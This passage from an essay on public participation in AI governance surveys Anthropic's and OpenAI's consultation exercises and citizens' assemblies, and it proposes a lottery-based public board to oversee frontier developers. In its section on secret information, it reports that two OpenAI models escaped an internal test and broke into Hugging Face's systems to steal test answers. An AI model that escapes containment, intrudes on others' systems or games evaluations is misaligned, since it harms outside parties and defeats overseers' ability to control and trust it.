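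*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' scores protects a minority if the software identifies it as a group. But if a minority makes up 10% of each of the two groups, and all its members reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and goes into the constitution.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the public's list. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a completely rewritten constitution. Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, says a small internal team wrote it with a few outside experts and Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many contributors inside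 and outside the company. Neither account mentions another public vote.

Anthropic has since consulted people in other ways. It used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted from AI, and published the results in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. It has also invited scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to discuss moral character. One of those conversations led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports markedly less misbehaviour in internal tests of the tool, though pausing to use it may have helped as much as the reminder. The participants influenced this experiment but had no right to be consulted again.

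Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its standing check on itself, elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure. In July 2026, the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, as its newest member. Anthropic (2026) says that trustees are chosen for their expertise, are independent of the company's management and hold no shares in it. The trust has more formal power than any public board described so far, but that power rests on company rules that can be amended, and members of the public cannot apply for a seat.

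### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which also set out plans to build on the results. Rappler reported that 85% of one funded team's participants wanted AI policies to be updated regularly as the technology changed.

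OpenAI did not repeat the grants in that form. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never grew into anything close to what the company's reach could support. But the company kept asking the public for opinions. It ran pilots with about 1,000 people, and in August 2025 it published a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says respondents largely agreed with the document and that the company made some changes where they disagreed.

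That is a clearer effect than the grants had, though OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. Spanish councils also chose among residents' proposals, and Font and colleagues found that the councils mostly picked the ones they already liked. A better test would be a change that respondents wanted but cost OpenAI money.

Meta has held larger discussions. Landemore describes a 2022 online forum on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and two later forums on generative AI, with more than 1,000 people each. None of the three companies has promised to repeat an exercise on a fixed date or to explain publicly why it rejects a recommendation.

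### Assemblies, local campaigns and a letter from employees

Civil society groups have mostly organised short panels and argued for longer ones. In November 2023, the British group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events around the government's AI safety summit and asked for their recommendations. It is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In 2026, the campaign published a white paper, sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies.

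More citizens' assemblies on AI have been proposed than held. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing people by lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be enough time to start with an in-person global assembly. She proposed that AI companies first use their own models to consult hundreds of millions of users, then hold online discussions, and later let assemblies amend or replace the results. She concedes that the users would be unrepresentative and that the models have values of their own. DemocracyNext, which promotes selection by lottery, also supports using it for AI, but reports in *AI governance* that it has no active project on the subject.

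A government runs the closest thing to a permanent assembly. About 65 Brussels residents are meeting in autumn 2026 for the region's fourth climate assembly, this time on digital technology (Hannaert 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). They will advise the regional government on making digital services fair and sustainable, which is quite different from overseeing the companies that build AI models.

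Campaigns against data centres have had more immediate effects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated in a 2025 report that $64 billion worth of American projects had been blocked or delayed. In August 2025, after weeks of protest about water and electricity, Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. These campaigners wanted to stop construction, so their success so far is little evidence of whether they would support a public board that oversees AI models.

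The most prominent demand of 2026 came from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The number soon passed 1,200, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early copy of the list has 1,134 entries, some anonymous, with 533 (47%) from Anthropic and 330 (29%) from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

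The letter does not create an institution or ask for a public role in one. If governments did build a monitoring body in response, its origin would be hard to classify as bottom-up. Organised people would have demanded it, but many of them would work for the companies it monitored, and some would run them. This resembles the pattern Stigler described, in which an industry obtains regulation for its own benefit. But the signatories have seen the unreleased models, so they can provide information that an outside campaign couldn't.

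| Body or exercise | Who started it | Who takes part | Standing institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Governments | Government experts | Yes |
| State safety laws | Legislators | Officials and auditors | Yes, as recurring duties |
| Manchester Compact | UK government | Governments | Not yet agreed |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Appointed experts | Yes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and a non-profit | A sample of Americans | No |
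| OpenAI's grants and surveys | OpenAI | Funded teams, then survey samples | No, though it has repeated surveys |
| Brussels assembly | Regional government | Residents chosen by lottery | Yes, with a new topic each time |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI company employees | Signatories | No |

Only the Brussels assembly is both participatory and permanent, and it doesn't oversee AI developers, so there are no successes or failures to count. The remaining question is whether the conditions that helped or harmed older bodies also hold for AI.

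### Dispersed people and distant decisions

Alaska's oil council draws its members from towns and fishing groups that one spill harmed. AI affects people everywhere, and they want different things from its overseers. An actor may worry about a copied voice, a parent about a chatbot, and a security researcher about automated hacking.

Public concern about AI is widespread. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of what people would accept. People who favour regulation in polls may never hear that a legislature has cut an oversight board's budget.

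Organised groups are more likely to notice. In March 2026, teachers' and actors' unions, Christian organisations, parents' groups and AI safety campaigns endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Several of these groups long predate current worries about AI and have a national membership, which Nashville's campaigners lacked when the state legislature turned against their board. The coalition's breadth might also keep it from becoming attached to one party.

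However, signing a declaration takes very little effort. The constituency hypothesis also applies to AI, but it predicts that any board relying on general public concern will struggle. The groups would need something specific to defend, such as a seat they can fill or a complaint procedure their members use.

### Secret information

Volunteers in Oakland waited two years for records on licence-plate readers, even though the readers stood in public view. An AI developer's most important information is harder for the public to find. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with parts removed, partly to protect intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the whole document.

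A public board could make good use of such material. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. If the models had never left OpenAI's computers, no outside victim could have raised the alarm.

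Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. A team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now has it at Anthropic. These evaluators can see far more than residents could at a monthly meeting, but they depend on the companies' permission. The older cases suggest turning that permission into a legal right, with penalties for delay. Even that isn't enough to keep an oversight body open, since the Office of Technology Assessment closed despite having the power to subpoena documents.

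### A handful of companies

Oversight is easier in some ways when only a few companies matter. A small staff can get to know each one, compare their incident reports and notice when one stops reporting. But a few rich companies can also easily organise against a regulator, and they employ many of the experts it would want to hire.

A small number of companies may also find it easier to agree on a slower pace. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone prefers to cooperate if everyone else does. Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 points to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 60%.

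If each rival is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, a company with two rivals can be 81% confident that both will (0.9²). With five rivals, the figure is 59% (0.9⁵), which is just too low. These numbers are invented, but they show how reliable monitoring could raise confidence enough. If it made each rival 95% likely to keep its word, the figure for five rivals would be 77%.

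Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by AI companies, who use those companies' own risk thresholds, can reassure a competitor or a foreign government. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both to act as a witness. The argument for independence is persuasive, but it is less clear that Beijing or Washington would trust an assembly more than its own intelligence services, and a board in one American state would reassure neither.

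### Companies that can move

Alyeska can't move the Valdez oil terminal to another state, so nearby residents have some leverage over the company. AI developers, however, can train a model in one place, employ researchers in another and sell the model almost anywhere. After Tucson refused to annex the land for the Project Blue data center, its developer pursued the project on the same site, just outside the city limits.

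A developer can move its data centres more easily than its customers, and it would lose a great deal by withdrawing from California or New York, so a law that applies to anyone selling there is difficult to escape by relocating. But one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a rule that took effect only when a model was sold would not have covered it. A law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally and apply to every developer with large sales in the state, wherever it does its research.

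National governments also fear losing their lead to another country, even if no company moves abroad. Landemore and Tang say the main argument against binding regulation in the United States is that China would win. A public board can't answer that argument alone. It would probably face pressure to be lenient with domestic companies, much as CAISI's new duties combine testing with promotion.

### Models that change within months

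Oakland's surveillance ordinance took about 20 months to go from first draft to adoption. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A board that spent 20 months agreeing on how to review human-led research could find that AI was leading much of that research by the time it finished.

This weakens one of the clearest earlier findings. In the study of 103 Brazilian councils, those with a statute were much harder for the president to abolish. For AI, a detailed statute would also be harder to update, and a list of required tests could be obsolete within a year. Legislators could use the statute to set what rarely needs to change, such as who sits on a board, how it is funded and which documents it can see. They could leave the tests and thresholds to regulations that an agency revises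 every few months.

Fast change also makes one-off participation less valuable. The public's principle on disability went into the constitution for a 2024 model. Anthropic rewrote the whole document less than two years later, and a standing body could have asked what had happened to the principle.

### A design for a public board

A state or national statute could create a 24-member board to oversee the developers of the most capable models. A lottery would select 15 members, and organised groups would appoint the other nine, as member organisations do for Alaska's council. The board could be movement-founded or government-created, depending on whether anyone had campaigned for it.

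The groups might include unions, parents' organisations, disability groups and towns with data centres. Their seats would give them a reason to defend the board, which matters most if legislators created it without public demand. The lottery members would hold the majority, so a founding coalition couldn't run the board for its own benefit. If 15 members were drawn purely at random, there would be a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of leaving out a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so the organisers would have to balance the draw by age, income, region and similar characteristics.

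Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative residents who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. CAISI would have a central role in compiling the training materials. But a council that will judge the government's work as well as the companies' should choose its own teachers, including some of the industry's critics.

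Several other features follow from older bodies' problems:

| Problem elsewhere | Rule for the AI board |
|---|---|
| Brazil's president cut councils whose membership rested on a decree | The statute fixes the number of members, how they are chosen and a minimum number of meetings |
| Oakland's commission struggled with empty seats | Election officials draw a replacement within 30 days, without the governor's approval |
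| Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment | Developers pay a levy and can't release a model while they owe it |
| Oakland's police and Alyeska were slow to hand over documents | Late documents bring daily fines, and the board can go to court |
| Councils and police departments ignored advice | Developers and regulators must answer each recommendation publicly within 30 days |

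A budget of $30 million a year would pay for engineers, lawyers and investigators. Split equally among six developers, it would cost each $5 million, or 1% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which New York's law starts to apply. Most of them would pay a far smaller share of their revenue. The money would still come from the industry, as it does in Alaska, but no company could reduce its payment because it disliked a finding.

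The board would see incident reports, full safety roadmaps, audits and safety test results, including those for models used internally. It could also order a developer to preserve evidence. OpenAI took a reasonable precaution when it deactivated and encrypted its research prototype after the Hugging Face incident, but investigators might need to examine such a model later. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers disclose test results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis, so at least one company accepts part of this disclosure in principle.

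Evidence from earlier bodies suggests that such a board would be hard for a governor or president to abolish but quite easy for a hostile legislature. A state board would also be vulnerable to Congress. The board would probably keep meeting, since neither its seats nor its money would depend on anyone's goodwill. Its influence is more doubtful. Oakland's council had to consider its commission's advice on Flock and approved the contract 7 to 1 anyway. A duty to reply would make rejecting such advice more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it.

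### The case against the board

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, considers four jobs a citizens' assembly might do: say what society values and how much risk it accepts, diagnose a technical incident, choose an emergency response, or review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The essay supports the first and last. It rejects the second because diagnosis requires speed, expertise and information that may be dangerous to share. For emergencies, it suggests that an assembly set limits in advance and let officials act within them.

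The same division would suit the board. If a model escaped from a test at night, engineers and a regulator would have to respond before 24 residents could meet. The residents could have decided months earlier how long a company may wait before telling the authorities, and could find out later whether it waited too long.

Reviewing decisions afterwards is of little use if the harm can't be undone. Police boards and oil councils work on problems that recur, so what they learn from one case can prevent the next. People who expect AI to cause a sudden, permanent loss of human control have good reason to fund technical testing and containment first. Letting an oversight board delay releases would only partly address their concern, since some of the danger comes from models that companies never release.

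Lack of expertise is a serious objection too. In Indonesia, residents who checked spending on a road could detect stolen wages but not stolen materials. Members of the public would be similarly bad at judging whether a test for biological weapons was well designed. If AISI's leaders are right that nobody can yet ensure that models behave as intended, even the board's own engineers would often be unsure. Residents could more easily answer questions about conduct, which juries routinely handle, such as whether a company had run the tests it promised and whether anyone had overruled staff who wanted to stop.

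The security risk depends on the document. If each of 24 members had a 1% chance per year of leaking something, through carelessness or under pressure, the chance of at least one leak would be 21% a year (1 − 0.99²⁴). Giving members Anthropic's full safety roadmap would add little risk, because every full-time employee can already read it, and at least 533 people at the company signed the July letter. But perhaps only 20 people have seen a report on how a model helped to design a pathogen, so giving it to members would more than double the number of people who could leak it. Members could leave such reports to a few staff with security clearance, who would tell them whether the company had fixed the problem.

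That arrangement makes the members dependent on their staff in the cases where mistakes would be worst. The state could reasonably spend the $30 million on more experts at AISI or METR instead of the residents, since experts would find more technical faults for the money. But experts tend to move between the companies, the institutes and the evaluators, and a minister can redirect an institute's work without a vote, as happened twice in 2025. The residents would be worth their cost only if they asked for things that experts under those pressures had let pass.

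Before passing a law, a state could test whether residents raise important issues that professional auditors miss. It could give 24 randomly chosen residents, with a few engineers to help them, a set of old incident reports that auditors had already reviewed. If they raised none, public trust would be the only remaining argument for the board.
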